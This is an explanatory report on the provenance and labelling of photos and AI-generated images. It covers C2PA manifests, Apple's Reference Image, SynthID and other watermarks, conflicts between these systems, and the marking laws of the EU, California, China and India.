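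More phones and cameras sign pictures now, but Young and colleagues still expected most files to have no recoverable provenance until C2PA is more common. They also worried that once it is, viewers might dismiss genuine footage of human rights abuses because the person filming had no signing device.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelling some AI content made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label.

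### Why platforms hold back

The companies have explained little. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok, speaking only on background, told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. None of them seems to have publicly blamed cost or privacy, so both explanations are inferences.

Cost is a plausible reason for a platform not to attach provenance data to images. A site may store each picture in several sizes and would have to hash and sign every one, and the manifests would make each download slightly larger. But TikTok already writes Content Credentials into downloaded files, so at least one very large platform can afford some of this work.

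Privacy is a better explanation for why sites strip metadata, because deleting all of it protects users who do not know it is there. But C2PA lets a later tool delete individual assertions, so a site could remove the location and keep the rest. Privacy also does not explain missing labels, because a site can read a manifest before deleting it.

There is more evidence that users object to the labels themselves. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta was putting "Made with AI" on photos they had only retouched, and that July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less likely to be false but also less informative. The complaints have continued. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes labels on photos whose owners had only removed the background in Canva, while actual AI images went unlabelled. Vít's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a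 sociální síť vidí AI* warns that people who merely took a photo can find an AI tag on it. According to YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026), some creators who avoid AI see the badge as a "scarlet letter".

A bare AI badge on the flood photo could easily cause such a dispute, and Young and colleagues describe how someone could cause one on purpose. An attacker makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo, the editing tool accurately records the edit, and a simple display then presents the photo as AI-made. They recommend showing where in the picture the edit is, with a thumbnail of the original if possible.

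Platforms also have little commercial reason to label more. Studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label, which hurts both the creator and the site. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms".

Some platforms have recently become stricter. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts from users who fail to label them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). It admitted that its systems would make mistakes and offered creators a review. X is testing labels that explain why its software flagged a post (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram also has a voluntary "AI creator" tag for accounts, which it tested while Meta's Oversight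 Board was criticising the company over deepfakes (Hypebeast, *Instagram Is Testing Voluntary "AI Creator" Labels*). None of these changes would show a reader the flood photo's manifest, though legal duties that start in 2027 may push platforms further.

Creators who dispute a YouTube label can remove it if it came from the platform's internal detection system, but not if it came from a more reliable signal. The rule is sensible because software that guesses from pixels will sometimes mislabel an honest photographer's work, and a valid manifest from an AI tool is much stronger evidence.

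### Finding a lost manifest

C2PA's proposed repair for stripping is to keep a second copy of the manifest on a server, called a manifest store. For the flood photo, a watermark would work like this:

1. The editing program hides an identification number in the picture's pixels.
2. It hashes the watermarked picture, signs the manifest and sends a copy to the store.
3. The social media site strips the manifest from the file, but the watermark remains.
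4. The reader's app decodes the number and fetches the manifest from the store.
5. The app hashes the picture on her phone and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

A fingerprint could also lead to the store, though less reliably.

Young and colleagues worked out what a validator could conclude about a file if a company used a linked manifest, watermark and fingerprint. They assumed that an AI system had made and signed the file on secure servers. They then listed 60 possible combinations of results from the three checks after various attacks and errors. Only 20 justified high confidence that the file was exactly what the company had signed.

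In 16 of those 20, the manifest was still in the file and matched it, so the other two checks were unnecessary. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. In two of these four, the file's own manifest did not match it, perhaps because an attacker had swapped it, and the watermark led to the right one. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. Even when it led to a manifest with a matching hash, the researchers called the result only a "possible match". The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so the count does not mean that a third of real files would pass.

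The requirement that hashes match is hard to meet on social media. If the site shrinks the flood photo, the watermark will probably survive and lead to the newspaper's manifest, but the hash will not match. Young and colleagues class this result as low confidence because the software can't distinguish harmless recompression from a deliberate change. They advise public tools to consider showing only high-confidence results. An app that followed this advice would not show the reader the newspaper's manifest, even after finding it.

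They do allow tools to show weaker results that are clearly marked as such, and a picture desk could use low-confidence matches as leads. For ordinary readers, the better solution is for the site to check the manifest on arrival and sign a new one for the smaller copy. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this and let users download the full manifest, but the repair would then depend on the same companies that now strip manifests.

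Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software that writes the manifest. They want camera makers to put signing inside protected hardware.

Public watermark decoders are also risky, because an attacker can submit many slightly altered copies of a picture, see which ones the decoder still recognises, and gradually learn how to remove or forge the mark. Using several watermarks or different keys makes this attack harder.

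Nobody has settled who should run the manifest stores. If each company runs its own, the reader's app has to find the right one, and a newspaper that stops paying for its store could lose the history of its old photos. A central store would be easier to search, but its operator could learn which pictures people were checking. Young and colleagues list both central and decentralised designs as subjects for further research.

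## Competing ways to mark real and generated images

A photo can also lack a C2PA manifest because the camera's maker prefers its own system. On 9 September 2026, Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro, whose Reference Image feature produces a signed picture of what the camera's sensor recorded. Google's SynthID and Meta's Content Seal are hidden watermarks for AI-made pictures. Software needs a separate way to check each system, and a watermark and a signed manifest can contradict each other about the same picture.

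### How Reference Image works

A phone's sensor records only one colour at each point, so software has to fill in the others and correct for the lens. If the phone signs the picture after this processing, an attacker can swap in other pixels before it is signed, but signed raw data can't be viewed as a picture. In a design post, Apple (2026) describes a system in which the sensor signs the raw data and Apple's servers process it later.

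If the photographer had taken the flood photo with an iPhone 18 Pro, the process would run as follows:

1. She turns on Reference mode, and the sensor restarts in a state in which its own firmware cannot alter the pixels.
2. She takes the picture, and the sensor signs the raw data. The sensor generated its own private key on the factory line and never releases it.
3. The phone's security chip signs details that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom.
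4. The phone stores the signed bundle, which Apple calls a "secure digital negative".
5. If she chooses to "develop" the negative, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data.
6. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the chip belong to the same iPhone, and do the minimum processing needed to produce a JPEG.
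7. The servers sign the JPEG on Apple's behalf. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the signature combines a conventional method with one meant to withstand quantum computers.

She now has her ordinary photo, which she can edit, and a Reference Image, which she cannot. If she removed the passer-by from the ordinary photo, he would still be in the Reference Image. This would help a picture editor, but if she had blurred a witness's face for safety, sharing the Reference Image would reveal it. She doesn't have to develop or share one.

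Apple's system also narrows down when she could have taken the picture. The phone collects a signed time-stamp from Apple about every 15 minutes and puts the latest one into the data that the sensor signs. It requests another after she takes the picture. If the phone received time-stamps at 13:58 and 14:08, she must have taken the photo between those times. If the flood had knocked out the mobile network until the evening, the range would be several hours wide. C2PA's optional time-stamp shows only the latest time she could have taken the photo.

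The servers also score how closely each picture matches what an Apple sensor should produce. If Apple finds fraud, it can revoke one picture or every picture from that sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls this the most reliable design yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. Gregory works at WITNESS, which argued for such a camera mode more than a decade ago and discussed it with Apple around 2016. Apple also briefed him before the launch.

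### Screens, staged scenes and missing countries

Reference Image proves that light reached a sensor, but the light can come from a screen. Somebody could photograph an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor in Reference mode and get a valid Apple signature. Apple's fraud score may not catch this, because the picture comes from an Apple sensor. Gregory notes that Apple does not specify whether its analysis looks for photographed screens, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time. Sony addresses the same trick by checking for a three-dimensional subject. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the problem on Hacker News and Reddit soon after the launch.

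iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) points out that the feature also can't detect whether people staged the scene. It works only with the main camera of the two Pro models, so photos from the telephoto lens don't qualify.

The developers InfoQ quotes also objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple promises that no outsider can tell whether two Reference Images came from the same phone. But since Apple can revoke every picture from one sensor, its system presumably keeps some protected link between pictures and sensors, and photographers have to trust Apple to guard it.

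At launch, Apple did not offer the feature in China, citing regulatory requirements. In the EU, owners of the new phones could not take Reference Images, but people with current Apple software could develop and view them. Apple did not explain the EU restriction in its announcement.

### What Apple says about C2PA

Apple criticises C2PA by name in its design post. It argues that provenance systems based on the standard add their data only after capture, so an attacker who compromises any step in the editing chain can corrupt the record without viewers noticing. Apple also warns that these systems can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a person or a device.

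The first criticism has some merit, as Adam Horshack's forgeries with a Nikon camera showed. But Apple is comparing its camera with C2PA's whole editing history, and Reference Image doesn't record edits. It lets a viewer compare two pictures and spot the missing passer-by, but unlike a C2PA manifest, it can't identify the program that removed him.

The privacy criticism applies to some products more than others. C2PA's signers are now normally products, but people can still link a camera's photos if it signs them all with the same certificate. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using each certificate for only one picture.

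Apple does not appear to have announced any way to export a Reference Image as a C2PA manifest or to link the two. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* examined text in a test version of Apple's software and found no use of C2PA. An editing program could still record the JPEG as an ingredient in a C2PA manifest. A C2PA validator could then confirm that nobody had altered that record, but it would not check Apple's signature. Apple has released tools that let other developers' apps display Reference Images, but the launch announcement lists these tools only for iPhones, iPads and Macs. A reader with an Android phone would probably have to rely on someone else's report of the result.

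### SynthID and the shared detector

SynthID is Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated content. A trained neural network adds it to a finished image. SynthID identifies images made wholly or partly with AI, whereas Reference Image authenticates camera pictures.

Other companies have begun to adopt Google's marking technology, apparently SynthID. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was using it. Apple promised to support it in a software update before the end of 2026 and plans to mark most edited images, depending on the edit. Apple had previously relied on metadata, which 9to5Mac quotes it as saying it updates even when a photo's owner removes only a small detail, such as a water bottle. The watermark should survive many uploads that delete metadata.

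Apple's announcement refers to "the SynthID standard", but Google developed and controls SynthID. In 2025 Google opened a detection website to selected journalists and researchers, and later that year it let users of its Gemini app upload a picture and ask whether Google's AI had made it. However, developers cannot build an independent SynthID detector from a published specification, whereas ProofMode could build a C2PA validator that way.

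Publishing such a specification would help attackers remove or forge the mark by trial and error, as any public watermark decoder does. Google can limit the number of tests on its own servers, but could not do so on a detector that anyone can download. C2PA does not face this risk because its validators need only public keys, which don't help a forger sign anything.

The detector is also a trained network, so a standards body would have to publish the network itself, not just a written description. It would have to replace the network whenever attackers broke it, and keep old versions so that people could check old pictures. It would also have to set a threshold, because two apps with the same detector can disagree if one requires a stronger signal.

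A more realistic standard would cover how an app submits a picture to each company's detector and how the company reports the result, which would let the companies keep their detectors secret. But the companies would learn which pictures people were checking, and they could refuse access or charge for it.

Meta's watermark, Content Seal, raises the same problem. Meta has released a family of open-source watermarking tools called Meta Seal, so outsiders can study the methods and detect marks they add themselves. They can't necessarily read the marks on Meta's own pictures, because Meta can use different models or settings there. To read those marks, outsiders probably depend on Meta's detection tool, which did badly when Reuters tested it on cropped pictures.

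### When the watermark and the manifest disagree

A program can add a truthful-looking manifest to an AI picture that still contains an AI watermark. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, published in March 2026, tested how easily this happens. The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available model, and kept one set unmarked. They marked the others with Pixel Seal, one of Meta's open-source watermarks, and either left them without a manifest or added an honest or misleading one.

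The honest manifest included C2PA's code for a picture made by AI. The misleading one left out the code and described an edit by a program called "PhotoEditor". The researchers did this without breaking any cryptography, because C2PA does not require a signer to declare that AI made a picture. The misleading manifest, as printed in the study, also lacks the "created" or "opened" action that C2PA has required since version 2.1, but a forger could add "opened" without revealing where the picture came from.

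They then submitted one picture to the Content Credentials Verify site in three forms. The site found no credentials in the version without a manifest. It identified the version with the honest manifest as AI-generated, but described the version with the misleading manifest as a human edit and did not mention AI. Its only warning for both signed versions was that the researchers' homemade certificate was unrecognised.

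The watermark remained readable throughout. It stores 256 bits, and the researchers counted it as present if at least 75% of them, or 192, matched the expected message. On average, 99.9% of the bits matched in marked pictures and 50.2% in unmarked ones, about what guessing would produce. An unmarked picture should match about 128 bits, give or take eight, so it is very unlikely to reach the threshold by chance.

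The researchers also compressed the marked pictures, cropped them by 10% or simulated a screenshot before adding the misleading manifest. The lowest match in any picture was 90.2%. Meta's own detection tool performed much worse on cropped pictures, but Reuters may have cropped more heavily, and the tool may look for a different mark.

Finally, the researchers checked the manifest and the watermark together. Their rule classified all 3,500 test files correctly, including 2,000 with misleading manifests. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the rule only compares two results, and both were reliable in this experiment. The test included no genuine photographs and only one type of watermark. If cropping made the watermark undetectable, nothing would contradict a misleading manifest.

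The rule also treats every valid manifest without a watermark as "authenticated content", even if the manifest openly says that AI made the picture. A public checker should draw more careful conclusions:

| Manifest | AI watermark | What the checker should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Nothing about the picture's origin |
| Missing or invalid | Found | AI probably made or changed the picture |
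| Valid, declares AI | Found or not found | AI made or changed the picture, according to the signer |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Not found | The signer's account stands, but it could be incomplete |
| Valid, does not mention AI | Found | The two records conflict, and somebody should look into it |

The researchers call a file in the last row an "authenticated fake", but that is too strong for a public label. Suppose an iPhone adds SynthID when the editor removes the passer-by, and another program later signs the photo without mentioning AI. The photo would fall into the last row even though it shows a real flood. An attacker could also copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photo to discredit it. The checker should report both records, and a picture desk should ask for the original.

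The researchers describe the gap as organisational and easy to close technically. But a joint check needs access to every relevant watermark detector, and companies have good security reasons to restrict access. The researchers' suggestion that C2PA require programs to check for watermarks before signing faces the same obstacle.

### When a large firm stays out

A common scheme benefits a small company more than a large one, because most people who receive a small company's photos use other companies' devices. Suppose one phone maker supplies 60% of all devices and another supplies 10%, and the people who receive their customers' photos use devices in the same proportions. Suppose also that a scheme is worth 100 points to a maker if all of those recipients can check the photos, and proportionally less if fewer can. If each maker's own scheme works only on its own devices, it is worth 60 points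 to the larger maker and 10 to the smaller, so switching to a common scheme gains them 40 and 90 points respectively.

The figures in this example are invented. Only a company's own devices can read its own scheme, but having one gives customers a reason to buy those devices, which is worth 15 points to the large maker and 2 to the small one. Joining the common scheme subtracts 10 points for certification and lost control, and half of all other companies' devices can read it. Supporting both schemes subtracts a further 5 points.

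| Choice | Large maker | Small maker |
|---|---|---|
| Own scheme only | 60 + 15 = 75 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| Common scheme only | 80 − 10 = 70 | 55 − 10 = 45 |
| Both | 80 + 15 − 15 = 80 | 55 + 2 − 15 = 42 |

In this example, the small maker joins the common scheme. The large maker does best by supporting both schemes, but if it had to choose one, it would keep its own. It would switch to the common scheme only if more than 62.5% of other companies' devices could read it, because the extra reach has to be worth more than 25 points. The small maker would switch at about 13%. A company with three-quarters of all devices would never switch, even if every other device supported the common scheme.

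More readers, cheaper certification or a penalty for staying out would change the large maker's choice. So would customers such as news agencies, if they accepted only photos they could check in the common format. In 2025, when PetaPixel found that a tool for reading Content Credentials had almost nothing to read, a large company gained very little by joining.

The pattern fits what several companies have done. Leica, Nikon, Sony, Fujifilm and Panasonic, which sell far fewer cameras than Apple sells phones, adopted or joined C2PA. Google uses C2PA manifests on Pixel photos and SynthID on AI output. Pennington (2025) called Apple a "glaring" omission from C2PA and guessed that it was protective about anything from outside. Apple cites security reasons, which are substantial enough that commercial motives may not be the whole explanation.

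The example may also explain why Apple adopted a rival's watermark while building its own camera system. Proof that a photo is real can help sell a phone. A mark showing that AI changed a photo has little appeal to the person who edited it and is useful mainly if other companies' software can read it. Apple therefore had less to lose by sharing a watermark than by sharing a camera system.

### Useful layers or separate silos

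Supporters of having several schemes can argue that each provides different evidence about the flood photo. A Reference Image shows that the passer-by was there, a C2PA manifest identifies the program that removed him, and SynthID can still indicate the AI edit after a social media site has deleted the manifest. The schemes also fail in different ways. If half of all manifests and 90% of watermarks survived reposting, and the losses were independent, 95% of pictures carrying both would keep at least one. Competition can also improve security. Apple's sensor signatures and signed time range address weaknesses that researchers have criticised in C2PA products, and give C2PA's members a design to match.

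There are also practical arguments against having competing systems. A newsroom whose photographers use iPhones and Sony cameras needs two ways of checking pictures, two lists of accepted signers and a policy for conflicts. PhotoWorkout warned before the launch that Apple could create a closed silo. Small camera makers cannot easily build an equivalent of Apple's servers, so their customers' photos might come to look less trustworthy. Using more detectors also produces more false alarms. If an app ran five AI watermark detectors and each wrongly flagged one genuine photo in 1,000, the app would wrongly flag about five in 1,000.

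Both arguments are sound, and which one applies to a reader depends on her software. If it reads all three records and explains conflicts, she benefits from the layers. If her phone reads only its manufacturer's scheme, the others are of no use to her. Apple could narrow that gap by having its servers add a C2PA manifest to the JPEG when they develop it. Apple's service would sign the manifest instead of the phone that took the photo, so the manifest would not have to identify the device. Apple would have to put the service through C2PA's certification, and it would lose some of the advantage of being the only company that can vouch for an iPhone photo.

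## What laws require of provenance standards

Apple could build a camera system separate from C2PA because no law required it to use a common format. Companies that offer AI image generators have less freedom because China has required labels on AI-made pictures since September 2025, and the EU and California began requiring marking on 2 August 2026.

Lawmakers can make a specific technical standard compulsory, as China did. Companies then know what to write into a file, but the law depends on a standard that may go out of date. Lawmakers can instead approve a standard and presume that any company following it complies, while letting others prove that a different method works. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems, though the standards for them are late, and it has a looser version for marking AI-generated content. Lawmakers can also require a result, such as a mark that software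 can detect, and let companies choose the method. California and India took this approach, though the wording of California's law also suggests a preference for certain methods.

| Date | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms in China |
| 20 February 2026 | AI tools and platforms in India |
| 2 August 2026 | Providers of new AI systems in the EU; large AI providers in California |
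| 2 December 2026 | Providers of AI systems already on the EU market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms and AI model hosting sites in California |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the EU code, which must make their watermark detectors work together |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California |

### Article 50 and its code

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. Straightening a photo would presumably be exempt, but removing a passer-by from it might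 not be. Businesses that use AI tools have a separate duty to tell viewers when a realistic image is a deepfake.

Independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how to meet these duties. It went through two drafts, in December 2025 and March 2026, before the final text of 10 June (Slaughter and May, 2026). The first draft would have placed firm obligations on signatories that make AI models. The final text only encourages them to build in marking, because Article 50 applies to finished systems.

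Signing is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to its text. Other companies have to convince national authorities, one by one, that their own methods are good enough.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, postponed one marking deadline, giving systems already on the market before August four more months (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Cooley (2026). Content circulating before 2 August needs no mark, although the Commission recommends adding one where feasible, according to Cobalt (2026). Since 2 December, providers of older systems have also risked fines of up to €15 million or 3%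 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### Two layers of marking

For most files, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires signatories both to embed an invisible watermark and to attach signed metadata stating whether AI made or changed the content. The metadata must include a time-stamp if the time is available to the system. Signatories may add fingerprints or logs but cannot rely on them alone.

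There are exceptions. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text below the code's threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no mark. One layer is also enough for a mainly instructive product that keeps its output inside a closed environment. A company may eventually use a single technique for other files if it can prove to the authorities that the technique performs as well as the code requires.

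The code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026) argues that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has an interest in that reading, since its own list of publishers depends on C2PA's format, but it is right that C2PA has no obvious rival. JPEG Trust, which would also qualify, uses the same format.

The code does not specify whose certificates a validator should accept. An AI company could sign its pictures with a certificate from an issuer outside C2PA's trust list and arguably comply with the code, even though a reader's app would report an unknown signer. The code also relaxes its rules on protecting signing keys when people run an AI system on their own computers and the key cannot be kept secret. This is realistic about open-source software, but anyone who extracts such a key can sign other files with it.

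Signatories must also try to preserve the metadata marks on files that users feed into their systems. If the newspaper's editor used a signatory's tool on the flood photo, the tool should keep the camera's manifest where it can. The code also encourages the tool to record what kind of change it made, such as object removal. Social media sites are only "encouraged" to preserve such marks, so the code does little about the weakest point in the chain. Slaughter and May ask whether the AI provider whose marks failed or the platform that carried the deepfake would be liable if someone stripped its marks and it then spread.

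For watermarks, the code acknowledges that no interoperability standard exists yet. By 2 February 2027 signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a common way for any app to send a query to a company's detector and interpret the answer;
- a "signpost" in the file that anyone can read and that identifies the right detector;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories that others can join;
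- another solution that works comparably well.

The code requires companies to delete uploaded pictures immediately after checking them, to protect the privacy of the people who submit them. Detection must be free, except that providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if it is expensive to run. They may not charge journalists, researchers or regulators.

Letting companies choose between solutions is a weakness of the code. If Google adopted the query method and a smaller company used a signpost, both could comply, but an app that supported only one method would miss the other company's pictures. The code calls for signatories to work towards common standards but sets no deadline for agreeing on one.

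WITNESS (2026) objected to the second draft on four grounds: privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain, models that anyone can download, and public reporting. On privacy, it pointed out that the draft addressed the risks of watermarks and logs but not those of signed metadata, the most widely used method. It thought the EU's general data protection law was not enough because companies disagree about what counts as personal data in a signed record. The final text encourages companies to leave sensitive information out of the AI record and put any they need in a separate field, but it still relies on data protection law for the rest.

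### California hints at a standard

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but a 2025 law, AB 853, delayed it to August to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review. Unlike the EU's rules, the act's marking duties do not cover text.

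Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. According to TechInformed, the disclosure must also follow widely accepted industry standards and, where feasible, be permanent or very hard to remove. A C2PA manifest can hold all this information but is easy to delete, so a provider would be wise to add a watermark. Providers must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. If a court counted one violation a day, a year's penalties would total about $1.8 million, far less than a large company could have to pay in the EU.

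AB 853 adds duties for online platforms, which Mayer Brown (2025) says include social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. From January 2027, these platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data and let users inspect it. They need to check only for data that follows widely adopted specifications from an "established standards-setting body", and it is unclear whether C2PA qualifies as one.

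The wording also treats providers and platforms differently. SynthID, which several large companies now use, might count as a widely accepted industry standard, so a provider could perhaps rely on it. But no standards body has adopted SynthID, so a platform would not have to look for it. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, acknowledged this problem in *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his follow-up bill, SB 1000. The bill would define provenance data using the same kind of specification for both groups. It would also extend the law to AI providers of any size and drop the duty to offer a visible label. The Senate passed the bill 33–1. On 10 August, eight days after the original act took effect, the bill was still awaiting an Assembly vote.

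Industry has become less hostile to such laws. In 2025 the trade groups TechNet and CCIA opposed AB 853 because they considered provenance and watermarking technology immature (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 853*). The Senate then dropped several duties for platforms and camera makers (California Senate, *AB 853*, 2025). By June 2026 TechNet was offering to support SB 1000 if lawmakers amended it.

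Camera makers' duties begin in 2028 and apply only to devices first produced for sale from then on. These will include future iPhones, but it is unclear whether Reference Image would satisfy the law, since photographers have to turn it on and Apple owns its format.

### China's own format, and India's open rule

The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies published draft labelling rules and a draft compulsory standard in September 2024. They issued the final rules in March 2025, and the rules and the standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect together on 1 September 2025, less than a year after the drafts came out. Companies had more than five months to work with the final text. In the EU, companies knew two years ahead that they would have to mark content, but the final code came out 53 days before the first deadline.

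GB 45438-2025 requires two kinds of label. The visible label on a picture must state in Chinese that AI generated or synthesised it, in characters whose height is at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. A user can ask for a copy without this label, but the company must then make the user responsible for labelling and keep records for at least six months.

The embedded label is a metadata field named "AIGC". It records whether the content is definitely, possibly or only suspected to be AI-made, which company produced it, and an identifying number for the content. It has similar entries for the platform that distributes the content, and reserved entries that companies can use for security. The standard does not require a C2PA signature. The agencies encourage watermarks but do not require them.

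Chinese platforms must check uploads for this field and show a visible label when they find it. They must also label content when the uploader declares that AI made it or when their own software detects signs of it, and add their own details to the metadata. California requires platforms to look for provenance data, but China also specifies what they must do when there is none.

A C2PA validator looks for a manifest, so it cannot treat the AIGC field as Content Credentials. A developer could make an app display the field too, and an AI company could copy its contents into a C2PA manifest. The original field would still be unsigned, so anyone could rewrite it.

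India's approach is closer to California's. In October 2025 the government proposed a visible label covering at least 10% of a picture. The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% minimum but still require a prominent label. Where feasible, they also require permanent metadata or another technical provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier for the tool used. They do not name C2PA or any other standard.

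### Marking one picture for every market

Suppose an AI company's model generates a square picture of an invented flood, 1,024 pixels on each side, and the company wants to release the same file everywhere. It would have to do roughly the following:

1. Add a visible label in Chinese at least 52 pixels high, because 5% of 1,024 is 51.2. Indian viewers would need a label that they can read too.
2. Embed an invisible watermark to follow the EU code.
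3. Write the AIGC field into the ordinary metadata.
4. Build a C2PA manifest with the code for AI-generated media and the details that California wants, then hash, time-stamp and sign it.
5. Offer a free detector that reads both the manifest and the watermark.

If a European business then published the picture as though the flood were real, it would have to add its own disclosure. The Commission has designed a set of icons for this purpose.

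| | EU code | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded record | Signed metadata | Method open | AIGC field | Metadata or another mechanism, where feasible |
| Invisible watermark | Required | One possible method | Encouraged | One possible method |
| Visible label | Required when a business publishes a deepfake | Provider must offer one | Required, unless the user asks for a copy without it | Required |

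The picture would normally fail C2PA's hash check if the company added the AIGC field after signing, or if a Chinese platform wrote its own details into the file. The company could avoid this by excluding the ordinary metadata from the hash, as C2PA has allowed since version 2.2, but then anyone could change the Chinese label without breaking the signature. Otherwise the platform would have to sign a new manifest, which Chinese law does not require.

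A company could instead make a different file for each market, but people would still share the files across borders. Google signed the EU code on 24 July 2026 and warned that overlapping labels could confuse the people they are meant to help (Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). PPC Land (2026) reported that Meta signed a few days later with much the same complaint. Both companies would benefit from lighter rules, but a flood picture with a Chinese caption, an Indian label and an EU icon would support their point. A picture can carry several embedded records without looking cluttered, so the laws' requirements for those records could converge first.

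### An assertion that did not exist

Even when officials name a standard, they can get its contents wrong. In January 2026 the Commission was consulting on how AI companies should recognise copyright holders' refusals to have their work mined for data (CEPIC, *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols*, 2026). The consultation, which was for the code on general-purpose AI rather than the one on marking, cited "C2PA TDM Assertions", the data mining feature that C2PA had removed two years earlier. C2PA (2026) replied on 22 January that it had publicly ruled such technology out of scope, though third parties could extend its format.

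If the Commission had put the reference into a final list, a photographer looking in C2PA's specification for a way to refuse AI training would have found none, and an AI company could have argued that it had no defined signal to obey.

C2PA corrected the mistake at the consultation stage, before it could do any harm. A law that cites a particular version of the standard may preserve features that C2PA has abandoned. If the law instead cites whatever version is current, C2PA's steering committee can change what the law requires without a public vote. The EU code and California's law avoid both problems by describing the kind of standard they want, but companies have to guess which ones qualify. China wrote its own standard, which can still fall behind the technology but which no outside consortium can change.

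### Whether deadlines have sped adoption

The clearest evidence that laws have changed what companies do comes from text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that future Claude models would watermark what they write, and that it and several other AI providers were doing this to comply with the AI Act. Critics complained that watermarking would make the writing worse, a risk companies would have had little commercial reason to take without a legal duty. C2PA's signed metadata cannot help with plain text.

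About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, just before the first deadline, and by 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Amazon, Apple and TikTok were not on the list, although three of them sit on C2PA's steering committee. They can comply with the law in other ways, so their absence does not show that they are ignoring it.

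The evidence that the law drove adoption is weaker for pictures. OpenAI's Sora for developers did not add Content Credentials to its videos in October 2025 but did by September 2026. That fits the legal timetable but doesn't prove that the law was the reason. Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act, and Adobe and Microsoft had helped found the group three years earlier. The law probably sped up work these companies had already chosen to do, though the later joiners may have expected regulation when they joined.

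Meta is a better test of the law's effect. In September 2026 its image generator still used an editable IPTC code without a signature. Meta had signed the EU code by then, but its existing generator had until 2 December to comply. If the generator's new images now carry signed metadata, the deadline will have led to a change that Meta's two years on C2PA's committee did not.

Legal deadlines have done less to advance the standards themselves. ISO 22144 was still a draft when the August 2026 duties began, and the EU and California both postponed some duties instead of waiting for it. Platforms have faced the weakest legal pressure so far, and their labelling remains inconsistent. California's platform duties, which begin on 1 January 2027, will be the first large test of whether the law can change that.

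## Whether standards bodies can keep pace with frontier AI

C2PA published its first specification ten months after its founding because engineers already knew how to hash a file and sign the result. Standard-setters have no comparable methods to build on for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments and AI laboratories are trying to write shared rules for deciding when a frontier model is safe enough to train further, use or release, while researchers still disagree about how to measure what a model can do.

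### Five things to standardise

Suppose a lab has trained a model that may be good at breaking into computer networks. A complete safety standard would have to settle five matters:

- **Capability tests:** which networks the model attacks, with what tools, how many times, and with its safeguards on or off.
- **Risk thresholds:** how well the model has to do before the lab must act.
- **Safeguards:** what the lab must add at each threshold, such as refusing certain requests, monitoring the model's activity or protecting it against theft.
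- **Incident reports:** what counts as an incident, who has to hear about it and how soon.
- **Evidence for outsiders:** what the lab shows an auditor, and how much access the auditor gets.

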